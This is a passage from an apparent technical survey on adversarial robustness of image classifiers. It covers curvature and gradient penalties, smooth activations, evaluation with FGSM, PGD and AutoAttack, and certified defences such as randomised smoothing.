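$$|\delta^\top \nabla \ell(x)| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{p_y}\big(\gamma(\epsilon,x) + |e|\big)},$$

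where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class and $e$ is the error of a quadratic approximation. Take an image with $p_y = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, and suppose that $e$ is negligible. The clean loss is 0.05, the slope adds at most 0.46 and the departure from linearity adds at most 0.1. The total of 0.61 is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the loss at which the correct class drops to a probability of one half, so no perturbation in the box can cause an error.

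The linear classifier described earlier, which had a score of 30 and a boundary 2.5/255 away, shows why a linear loss is a much stronger requirement than linear scores. At the clean image, its cross-entropy loss and gradient are almost zero, so the gradient predicts almost no change in the loss. At the worst corner of an 8/255 box, the score is about −66 and the loss is about 66, so $\gamma$ is about 66 even though the scores have no curvature. Penalising the curvature of the loss can therefore move the boundary farther from the image as well as reduce the curvature between them.

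Qin and colleagues turned the measure into a training penalty, local linearity regularisation. For each image, training starts at a random point in the box and takes a few gradient steps towards the perturbation $\delta^*$ at which the linear prediction is worst. It then minimises

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon,x) + \mu\,|\delta^{*\top}\nabla\ell(x)|.$$

The search can end in any direction, including one far from the gradient. The comparison of this goal with ordinary adversarial training limited both searches to one or two steps and set $\mu$ to zero.

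| Training on CIFAR-10 | Steps in the search | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 2 | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| Linearity penalty | 1 | 93.0% | 1.6% |
| Linearity penalty | 2 | 90.5% | 44.5% |

With two steps, the penalty brought $\gamma$ to about the level of 20-step adversarial training. This is strong evidence that an irregular loss caused the two-step adversarial network to fail, since the network trained to avoid irregularity resisted the same attack. However, the one-step result shows that a weak search can still make the penalty less effective.

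With a longer search and the slope term included, the method reached 52.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack, compared with 49.8% for adversarial training on the same architecture. It also lost less accuracy when the attack was strengthened in a test on a smaller network, dropping 2.2 points compared with 5.6 for adversarial training. On ImageNet at 4/255, two search steps gave 47.0% robust accuracy, while adversarial training with 30 steps gave 39.7% and took five times as long. At 16/255, both methods were about 6% accurate under attack, and clean accuracy was lower with the linearity penalty, at 51.2% compared with 64.1%.

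The slope term mattered more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Removing it lowered robust accuracy from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet, but only from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10.

### Adding a curvature penalty to single-step training

Huang and colleagues added a penalty like CURE's to FGSM training. They minimised the loss at the FGSM point plus a multiple of their curvature measure, which is the length of the change in the gradient over the full FGSM step. They reasoned that if the gradient did not change along the step, FGSM and PGD would produce the same training images and therefore the same robustness.

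| Training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.9% | 90.8% | 9.1% |
| FGSM with the curvature penalty | 78.9% | 51.0% | 45.8% |
| PGD | 74.6% | 50.6% | 44.4% |

The penalty cut the gap between the two attacks from 82 points to 5, and training took half as long as 20-step PGD training. The penalised network was at least 57.7% accurate on perturbations transferred from PGD-trained networks. These perturbations were therefore weaker than PGD run on the network itself, so there was no sign of gradient masking.

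Networks with lower curvature were not always more robust. Huang and colleagues trained six architectures in this way, and the smallest had both the lowest curvature (0.245) and the lowest PGD accuracy (40.8%). A WideResNet about a hundred times larger had a curvature of 0.319 and an accuracy of 47.7%. The small network probably lacked the capacity to fit the perturbed images, and a smoother loss cannot make up for that.

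Later methods penalise curvature without comparing gradients. Teymourian and colleagues describe one called ELLE, which Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024. It draws two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ in the box, picks a point $x_c$ at a random fraction $\alpha$ of the way between them, and penalises

$$\big|\ell(x_c) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(x_a) - \alpha\,\ell(x_b)\big|^2.$$

On a quadratic loss, the slope terms cancel and the expression inside the bars equals $-\frac{1}{2}\alpha(1-\alpha)$ times the curvature term $(x_b-x_a)^\top H (x_b-x_a)$. ELLE therefore penalises curvature between random points, while the loss at the FGSM point still penalises the slope. ELLE needs three forward passes and prevents catastrophic overfitting even with large perturbation budgets and long training runs.

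Random directions can thus be useful in training even though they rarely lead to an error. The curvature along a random line includes a small contribution from every curved direction, and training adds up these contributions over many images and updates. An attacker gains little from averaging over random directions because an attack needs one particular direction.

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also penalises the error of the linear prediction during single-step training and scales the step size. Sivashankar and Selvam's small network suggests that such penalties may not always be necessary.

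Explicit penalties on input curvature slow training, which is one reason to look for alternatives. In experiments on the stability of explanations for a network's answers, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) found that these penalties made training take about four times as long as standard training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) instead changes the norm that shapes the single attack step used in training. On CIFAR-10, this method reaches 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack with 1.42 times the compute of FGSM training.

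### Separating curvature from slope

CURE and local linearity regularisation can both lower the slope of the loss along with its curvature, so their success doesn't show which change was responsible. Srinivas and colleagues separated the two by dividing the size of the Hessian by the length of the gradient:

$$C(x) = \frac{\|H\|_2}{\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_2 + \varepsilon},$$

where $\|H\|_2$ is the largest eigenvalue, ignoring its sign, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the loss by ten leaves this normalised curvature almost unchanged. It also limits how far the gradient can turn over a short step, since that turn depends on curvature relative to slope.

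They then built networks with low normalised curvature and no penalty on the gradient. These networks use a smooth activation function whose sharpness can be adjusted and penalised during training, and they limit how much each layer can amplify its input. The next table shows the PGD accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 at two Euclidean budgets. All of them had clean accuracy between 76% and 78%.

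| Training | Gradient length | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Normalised curvature | PGD, budget 0.1 | PGD, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
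| Multi-step | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

Accuracy rose by only two points when normalised curvature fell to about a quarter of its original value but the gradient stayed large. This fits the earlier calculation for a steep loss, in which removing all the curvature barely changed the distance to the nearest error. A straighter loss should make FGSM better at approximating the worst perturbation, but here it did little to weaken PGD.

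CURE and a direct gradient penalty produced the same average gradient length and almost the same robust accuracy. Much of CURE's benefit in this experiment may therefore have come from smaller gradients. This weakens the claim by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that reduced curvature drives the robustness of adversarial training.

Curvature did matter once the gradient was small. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty gained 0.8 points at a budget of 0.05, 2.3 at 0.1, 3.8 at 0.15 and 4.6 at 0.2. This increase would be expected because the curvature term grows with the square of the perturbation. Curvature could matter more at the usual budget of 8/255 per pixel, which is much larger than these budgets: a full step on every pixel has a Euclidean length of about 1.74.

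*Deferred Poisoning* (2024) raises curvature instead of lowering it, altering the training data so that the model's loss curves more sharply around its inputs. This makes the model more vulnerable. Flattening the loss with respect to the weights did not work as a defence, so the paper proposes lowering the input curvature directly. Raising the curvature of the loss may also raise its slope, so this experiment doesn't separate the effects of curvature and slope either.

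Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, show how much robustness a slope penalty alone can give on ImageNet. They add a multiple of $\epsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1$ to the loss on clean images. If the loss were linear, an FGSM step would raise it by $\epsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1$, so training minimises this predicted increase without generating adversarial examples.

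At a perturbation budget of 4/255, a vision transformer trained this way had 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.1% for three-step adversarial training, but its training took only about 60% as much computation. The gap shrank to 1.2 points at 2/255 and 0.4 points at 1/255. Gradient masking seems unlikely, because perturbations transferred from the adversarially trained network were less effective than PGD on the network itself (63.6% accuracy compared with 54%), and doubling the length of most of AutoAttack's attacks changed their success rate by only 0.02 points.

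Single-step training with a random start collapsed on the same architecture. At epoch 57, the model's accuracy was 52% under FGSM and 9.8% under PGD. Training with the gradient penalty did not collapse, although it also uses only first derivatives near the clean image.

The penalty also removed nearly all the curvature at the clean image. The largest Hessian eigenvalue averaged about a million after normal training, 0.79 with the gradient penalty and 0.75 after adversarial training. The normalised curvature of the two robust networks was almost identical, at 2.15 and 2.17. Despite their similar curvature, the two networks differ in robustness by 4.5 points under AutoAttack.

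The difference appeared farther from the clean image. Along the path of a five-step PGD attack, the gradient and the normalised curvature grew faster in the gradient-penalised network. Its average ELLE-style linearity error over the whole box was also more than twice as large ($1.9 \times 10^{-5}$ against $8.2 \times 10^{-6}$). Measuring curvature only at the clean image can therefore miss the bending that a multi-step attack exploits a short distance away.

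Moving the gradient penalty to images with random noise raised accuracy only from 51.7% to 52.0%. Random noise seems to rarely move images to the places where this network's loss still curves.

### Smoother activation functions

How well the gradient penalty works depends heavily on the activation function. Using the penalty on a ResNet-50 with ReLU, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues got only 6.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, and clean accuracy dropped to 16.9%. With GeLU, a smooth alternative, robust accuracy was 30.0%. Adversarial training worked with both, reaching 31.6% robust accuracy with ReLU and 32.6% with GeLU. The researchers attribute the penalty's failure with ReLU to abrupt changes in the network's gradient, which make a penalty on that gradient hard to minimise.

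Smooth activations also limit the input Hessian directly. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, illustrate this with a two-layer network $f(x) = w_2^\top \sigma(w_1 x)$, whose Hessian is

$$\nabla^2 f(x) = w_1^\top \, \text{diag}\big(\sigma''(w_1x) \odot w_2\big)\, w_1,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each hidden unit bends the output along its own weight vector, by an amount proportional to the activation's second derivative $\sigma''$. In multi-step-trained ResNet-18 networks, they found that activations with larger second derivatives did produce larger Hessian eigenvalues.

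Activation functions with lower curvature narrowed the gap in robustness between training and test images, but did little to improve robustness on the test images. With ReLU, PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82.5% on training images and 49.3% on test images, a gap of 33.2 points. With SiLU, a smooth activation with a small second derivative, it was 56.2% and 48.9%, a gap of 7.2 points. On CIFAR-100, SiLU finished training with 24.3% PGD accuracy, compared with 18.8% for ReLU, because the ReLU network had lost robustness late in training. When both networks were stopped at their best point, they were equal at about 26%.

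Too little curvature can reduce robustness. Singla and colleagues varied the sharpness $\beta$ of the activation $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(\beta x)$, which is SiLU at $\beta = 1$ and approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 45.2% at $\beta = 0.5$ to 50.6% at $\beta = 10$, even though the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images widened from 2 to 39 points.

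Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar optimum with three methods of adversarial training. Accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. The best activation in the earlier experiment, with $\beta = 10$, has a largest second derivative of 5, while SiLU's is only 0.5. They argue that too little curvature leaves the network unable to represent the task, and that too much sharpens the loss with respect to the weights. They trained only once per setting and did not measure the input Hessian, so the decline above 10 may have little to do with the curvature of the loss around an image.

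## What attacks can show about smoothness, and what guarantees add

Training experiments mostly measure a network's robustness by its accuracy under attack, but a failed attack does not prove that no error exists. Comparing several attacks shows whether the network's gradients can be trusted, but only a mathematical guarantee covers every perturbation within the budget.

### Reading the gap between FGSM and PGD

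High accuracy under FGSM and low accuracy under PGD show that the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide to the errors within the budget. The model is vulnerable, because PGD found them. The gap alone isn't enough to tell whether the single step had the wrong direction or the wrong length. Repeating FGSM at half and a quarter of the budget helps distinguish the two.

A small gap is harder to interpret. If both accuracies are low, the model is fragile, though its loss may be smooth. The linear classifiers described earlier behave this way, as did the Tiny ImageNet network that Kim and colleagues trained with GradAlign. If both are high, the model may be robust, or both attacks may miss adversarial examples because the gradients are useless throughout the box. In that case, it doesn't help that PGD computes more gradients than FGSM.

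*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives an extreme example. A CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues was 93.5% accurate on clean images and 89.5% accurate after 100 gradient steps on the cross-entropy loss. Even if FGSM had caused no errors, the gap between the network's accuracy under the two attacks would have been only 4 points. A similar attack on a different loss function cut accuracy to 0.5%.

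The choice of loss matters because the cross-entropy gradient can vanish, as it did in the ballot-reading networks mentioned earlier. If $z_i$ is the score for class $i$ and $p_i$ its probability, the gradient is

$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla z_i.$$

If the correct class's score is 200 points above every other class's, each of the other probabilities is at most $e^{-200} \approx 10^{-87}$. That is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer returns a gradient of exactly zero. Dividing all the scores by ten raises this upper limit to $e^{-20} \approx 2 \times 10^{-9}$, which the computer can represent, and leaves every answer unchanged. Croce and Hein did this to a network by Atzmon and colleagues whose gradients were almost entirely zeros, and PGD began to work.

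Such a network would also seem to have almost no loss curvature at the clean image, because the second derivatives vanish along with the probabilities. Low measured curvature is therefore no protection against this mistake. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR),

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten does not change it.

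### Warning signs from 2018

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, and their attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Some defences used operations that have no useful derivative, some added randomness at test time, and others involved such long computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. The designers built in these obstacles, whereas the network that Tramèr and colleagues studied learned to mask its gradients during training.

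Athalye and colleagues list five signs of the problem.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A single-step attack causes more errors than a multi-step one | The multi-step attack should be stronger, so it has probably got stuck |
| A black-box attack causes more errors than a white-box one | The white-box attacker has all the same information and more |
| An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images | The attacker could simply replace the image with one from another class |
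| Random sampling finds errors where a gradient attack finds none | A useful gradient should lead to errors far more efficiently |
| A larger budget does not cause more errors | Every perturbation allowed by the smaller budget is still allowed |

The first sign, single-step attacks outperforming multi-step ones, is the reverse of the usual gap, in which PGD succeeds and FGSM fails. The last sign appeared in the single-step-trained network of Kurakin and colleagues, whose accuracy under single-step attacks barely changed with the budget. Athalye and colleagues found no evidence of obfuscated gradients in the multi-step-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, but they warn that the signs may not reveal every case.

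### More steps and more starting points

Extra steps help if the attack is still making progress, and restarts help if it has stopped at a poor local maximum. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so the number of steps is a weak indicator of an attack's strength.

Their Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it continues from the best point found. With cross-entropy loss, it beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks. The exceptions were mainly networks with misleading gradients, where a fixed step of twice the budget worked best. Steps that long can cross the whole box, so they probably helped by sampling many distant points.

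*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness using established attacks* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) shows how much restarts can matter. Croce and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against maximum-norm perturbations, but they limited the size of their own perturbations in the Euclidean norm. The table gives the network's accuracy on 500 test images.

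| Euclidean budget | PGD, one start | PGD, 10,000 starts | Search through linear regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 88.6% | 74.8% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 3.2% |
| 3.0 | 65.8% | 6.4% | 0.0% |

The search in the last column uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear within each of a huge number of regions, so a standard optimisation method can find the nearest error inside any one region. The search starts at a misclassified point between the image and a training image of another class. It then samples points near the best error so far and repeats the optimisation in each new region it reaches. A misleading gradient at the clean image therefore doesn't affect the search.

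These results do not refute the network's robustness in the norm used for training. Croce and Hein later measured 88.5% accuracy in that norm at a budget of 0.3. The region search is also not always the stronger attack. On a network trained with Euclidean PGD, 10,000 restarts left 36.6% accuracy at a budget of 2.5, compared with 41.6% for the region search.

### Attacks that do not use the model's gradient

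A gradient-free attack tests perturbations and keeps those that bring the image closer to an error. Square Attack does this by random search, using only the model's scores. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 53.1% under Square Attack and 44.8% under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, as expected if the gradient is useful. On the network of Pang and colleagues, accuracy was 35.8% under Square Attack and 89.5% under Auto-PGD, so the gradient had clearly failed to guide Auto-PGD. A random search that finds nothing is weak evidence of robustness, because random directions rarely lead to the nearest error.

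Transferred perturbations also bypass masking, because they come from another model's gradients. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, includes a network with an added layer that solves a differential equation. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.3%, but perturbations from the network it was based on reduced this to 64.2%. The original network scores 66.6%, so the new layer seems to have made attacks harder to compute without making the classifier more robust.

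Some recent defences require this kind of test. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, adds a classification step whose output can jump after a tiny change to the image. Ordinary gradient attacks fail on this step, so Wang computes perturbations on several substitute models, including the original classifier without the added step. Perturbations computed on other substitutes might still cause more errors.

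### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using cross-entropy loss and the other using a version of the DLR loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, but searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, searches without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

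The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The last network uses k-winners-take-all, an activation that keeps only the largest values in each layer, so its scores can jump when the input changes slightly.

| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, multi-step | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
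| Wong and colleagues, single-step | 83.3% | 45.9% | 43.2% | 43.7% | 53.3% | 43.2% | 46.1% |
| CURE | 83.1% | 41.7% | 38.5% | 39.0% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 41.4% |
| Local linearity regularisation | 86.3% | 55.7% | 52.9% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
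| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

For the first four networks, the three gradient-based attacks give similar accuracies and Square Attack is weaker. The single-step-trained network and the two trained with smoothness penalties therefore look robust, though two of the three are slightly less robust than first reported. In each of the last three rows, at least one gradient-based attack fails badly, as shown by the much lower accuracy under another attack. Across 49 networks without randomness, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and the drop exceeded 10 points for 13.

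Pan ran the full suite on CIFAR-10 networks trained with the single-step method with weight resets. FAB and Square Attack found no errors that the two Auto-PGD attacks had missed, which is consistent with the absence of gradient masking.

AutoAttack can still miss errors. RobustBench now lists the k-winners-take-all network at 7.4% robust accuracy, after an evaluation that restarted Square Attack 30 times. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a defence with an unusual component still needs testing with an attack designed for it.

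### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2026

The best result on RobustBench is 73.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, from a network that is 93.7% accurate on clean images (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*). A modified version, MeanSparse, scores 75.3% under AutoAttack but 73.1% under an attack adapted to its extra component, slightly below the original network's 73.7%.

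*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks models by AutoAttack alone and so puts MeanSparse first. It surveys 98 CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, none published after 2024. On average, their clean accuracy was 7.6 points below that of normally trained models with the same or a similar architecture.

Newer papers report gains for smaller networks. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses the internal features of an image-generating model as an extra training signal, which raised the robust accuracy of a mid-sized network from 67.3% to 67.9%.

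Bartoldson and colleagues trained the leading network without an explicit curvature penalty. They used ten-step PGD on 300 million synthetic images, with a loss that balances clean and robust accuracy. They also used the SiLU activation function, whose small second derivative limits curvature indirectly. The leaderboard's descriptions of the other top-five entries include synthetic data, architecture or MeanSparse, but no curvature penalty.

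Networks trained with explicit smoothness penalties rank much lower. Local linearity regularisation is 69th with 52.8%, GradAlign 80th with 43.9% and CURE 87th with 38.5%. But these date from 2019 and 2020, before synthetic data raised scores, so their ranks are weak evidence of whether such a penalty would help a large network today. Local linearity regularisation still beats the network of Mądry and colleagues by almost nine points.

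Larger networks and more data may not close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. In a small study, they estimated that people would also score about 90% on the attacked images, because some perturbations change the picture so much that its original label no longer fits. A smoother boundary should not remove the errors counted on those images, since the classifier may be right to change its answer.

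### How attackers can use a flat boundary

The flatter boundary that multi-step training produces can also help an attacker who sees only the predicted label. This attacker has no gradient, but can find a point on the boundary and test small random displacements $\delta_i$ around it. Sun gives the usual estimate of the boundary's normal as

$$\hat{n} \propto \sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_i\,\delta_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is $+1$ if the displaced image is misclassified and $-1$ otherwise. On a flat boundary, the parts of the displacements that run along the surface tend to cancel, while the parts along the normal add up. For $N$ tests in $d$ dimensions, the cosine between the estimate and the true normal is about

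$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{N + \pi d/2}}.$$

On CIFAR-10, this is 0.41 after 1,000 tests and 0.82 after 10,000. If the boundary bends strongly, moving along the surface can also change the label, which makes the estimate less accurate.

*Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai, 2021) compares a normally trained ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained on multi-step attacks, both on ImageNet. Its robustness gain is the length of the perturbation needed to fool the robust network, divided by the length needed to fool the normal one. Against DeepFool, which uses gradients, the average length was 0.209 for the normal network and 3.618 for the robust one, a gain of about 17. The gain was lower against attackers who saw only labels, and it grew as they made more queries.

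Label-only attackers also needed larger perturbations for the robust network than for the normal one. The lower gain doesn't mean that they can fool the robust network more easily than attackers with full access can. Flatness may not explain all of the difference, because with few queries an attack's perturbation is far from the shortest one on either network, which would pull the ratio towards 1.

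Comparing two label-only attacks gives more direct evidence. GeoDA, which assumes that the boundary is nearly flat, performed about as well as HopSkipJump on the normal network. On the robust network, GeoDA found much smaller perturbations than HopSkipJump with the same number of queries. DeepFool also needed a median of four steps on the normal network but two on the robust one, where its linear approximation was more accurate. The robust network's flatter boundary was easier to find, even though it was much farther from the images.

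### Guarantees from a limit on slope

A guarantee proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer, whatever its direction and however many steps an attacker takes to find it. The simplest uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. Let $F$ be the true class's score minus another class's score, and suppose that $F$ never changes by more than $K$ per unit of Euclidean distance. Then

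$$F(x+r) \ge F(x) - K\|r\|_2,$$

so the other class cannot win as long as $\|r\|_2 < F(x)/K$. Taking the smallest such distance over all the other classes gives the guaranteed radius.

For the linear classifier described earlier, this gives 0.54, the exact distance to the boundary. For a deep network, multiplying the largest amplification of each layer gives an upper limit on the slope, but usually a loose one. Ten layers that can each at most double a distance give $K = 1024$, and a score difference of 30 then guarantees a radius of only 0.03. The real slope may be far smaller, because the change that one layer amplifies most may not be the one that the next layer amplifies most. Training can keep $K$ small, but this restricts the functions that the network can learn.

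A limit on slope allows a boundary of any shape. If $F$ is the distance to the boundary, with a negative sign on one side, it never changes by more than 1 per unit of distance, even if the boundary is full of sharp corners. A model can therefore have a guaranteed radius around an image and a jagged boundary outside it.

### Guarantees from averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier by averaging an existing one over random noise:

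$$f_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[f(x+\eta)\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $f$ gives a probability for each class, and every pixel receives independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Adversarial Boot Camp*, show that a perturbation which changes the smoothed answer must have a length of at least

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,(p_1 - p_2),$$

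where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest averaged probabilities. This is another Lipschitz bound. Moving the image a short distance barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so each averaged probability has a slope of at most $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. The difference between two of them can change at most twice as fast.

With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_1 = 0.90$ and $p_2 = 0.05$, the radius is $0.25 \times 1.253 \times 0.85 \approx 0.27$. Cohen and colleagues had proved a tighter formula in 2019, $\frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big]$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Their formula gives a radius of 0.37 for the same values.

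Averaging also limits curvature. The second derivative of each averaged probability along any unit direction is at most about $0.48/\sigma^2$ in size, however irregular the original network is. Smoothing therefore limits slope and curvature in every direction, including those that random tests would almost never find. Sun's measurements on ImageNet are consistent with this. At distances of 30 to 40, the typical boundary curvature was 26 after normal training, 2.5 for a network designed for smoothing with $\sigma = 0.25$, and 1.2 for one designed for smoothing with $\sigma = 1$.

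The guarantee applies only to the averaged classifier, which must be computed by running the original network on many noisy copies of each input. Because this average is an estimate, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. Campbell and colleagues avoid the copies by training a network to imitate the average, with a penalty on its gradient. In their tests, ordinary classification with smoothing took about five times as long as a single run of this network on CIFAR-10 and eight times as long on ImageNet. But the proof requires the exact average, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to a network that only approximates it.

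Large radii also require strong noise, which hides detail in the image. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean guarantee needs a radius of 1.74 to cover every perturbation of up to 8/255 per pixel. Even with $p_1 = 0.99$ and $p_2 = 0.01$, the tighter formula then requires a $\sigma$ of 0.75, three quarters of the pixel range.

### Guarantees from a limit on curvature

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, start from a limit on the curvature of $F$ that holds everywhere. If the eigenvalues of its Hessian always lie between a negative number $m$ and a positive number $M$, they can compute a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. For any number $\eta$,

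$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{distance to } F=0)^2 \;\ge\; \min_{x'} \Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\|x'-x\|_2^2 + \eta F(x')\Big],$$

because the second term is zero on the boundary, and a minimum over all points cannot exceed the minimum over the boundary alone. The right-hand side is normally hard to compute. But when $\eta$ lies between $-1/M$ and $-1/m$, the squared distance curves upwards enough to outweigh any downward curvature of $\eta F$. The problem is then convex, so an algorithm can find its true minimum. Singla and Feizi choose the $\eta$ in this range that gives the largest bound.

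In the earlier example with two directions, the classifier errs once the loss has risen by 2, so $F = 2 - r_1 - 3r_2^2$. The curvature limit is $m = -6$, and $\eta$ can be at most $1/6$. With $\eta = 1/6$, the right-hand side is 0.319, which guarantees a distance of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.319} \approx 0.799$, exactly the distance to the nearest error. If the only known limit were $m = -60$, $\eta$ could be at most $1/60$ and the guarantee would shrink to 0.258, although the classifier is the same.

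A useful certificate therefore needs a tight curvature limit. Singla and Feizi derive one from the network's weights and the largest and smallest second derivatives of its activation function, so the basic method does not cover ReLU networks. They also penalise this limit during training. Their penalty, unlike CURE's, applies to a limit that holds at every input and in every direction.

Their results are for small, fully connected networks on MNIST. For networks with two, three and four layers, their method could guarantee correct answers on 69.8%, 57.8% and 53.2% of test images, compared with about 45% for an earlier method that tracks the range of values each unit can take. Their method also found the provably closest adversarial example for 44%, 23% and 20% of images. The decline with depth is consistent with the curvature limit becoming looser as layers are added.

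### Proven and measured accuracy

When a proof and an attack give similar results, they narrow a model's true robustness to a small range. RobustBench describes one of its CIFAR-10 entries, a five-layer network from 2020, as verifiably robust. At 8/255, its proven accuracy is 32.2% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.6%, so the true figure lies between the two. But its clean accuracy is only 44.7%, and the leading network, which has no such proof, has 73.7% accuracy under attack.

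Guarantees can require giving up much less accuracy on simple images. Croce and Hein found that the MNIST network that best resisted AutoAttack was one trained for provable robustness. At a maximum-norm budget of 0.3, its accuracy was 94.0% under attack and provably at least 93.3%. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on multi-step attacks reached 88.5% under attack.
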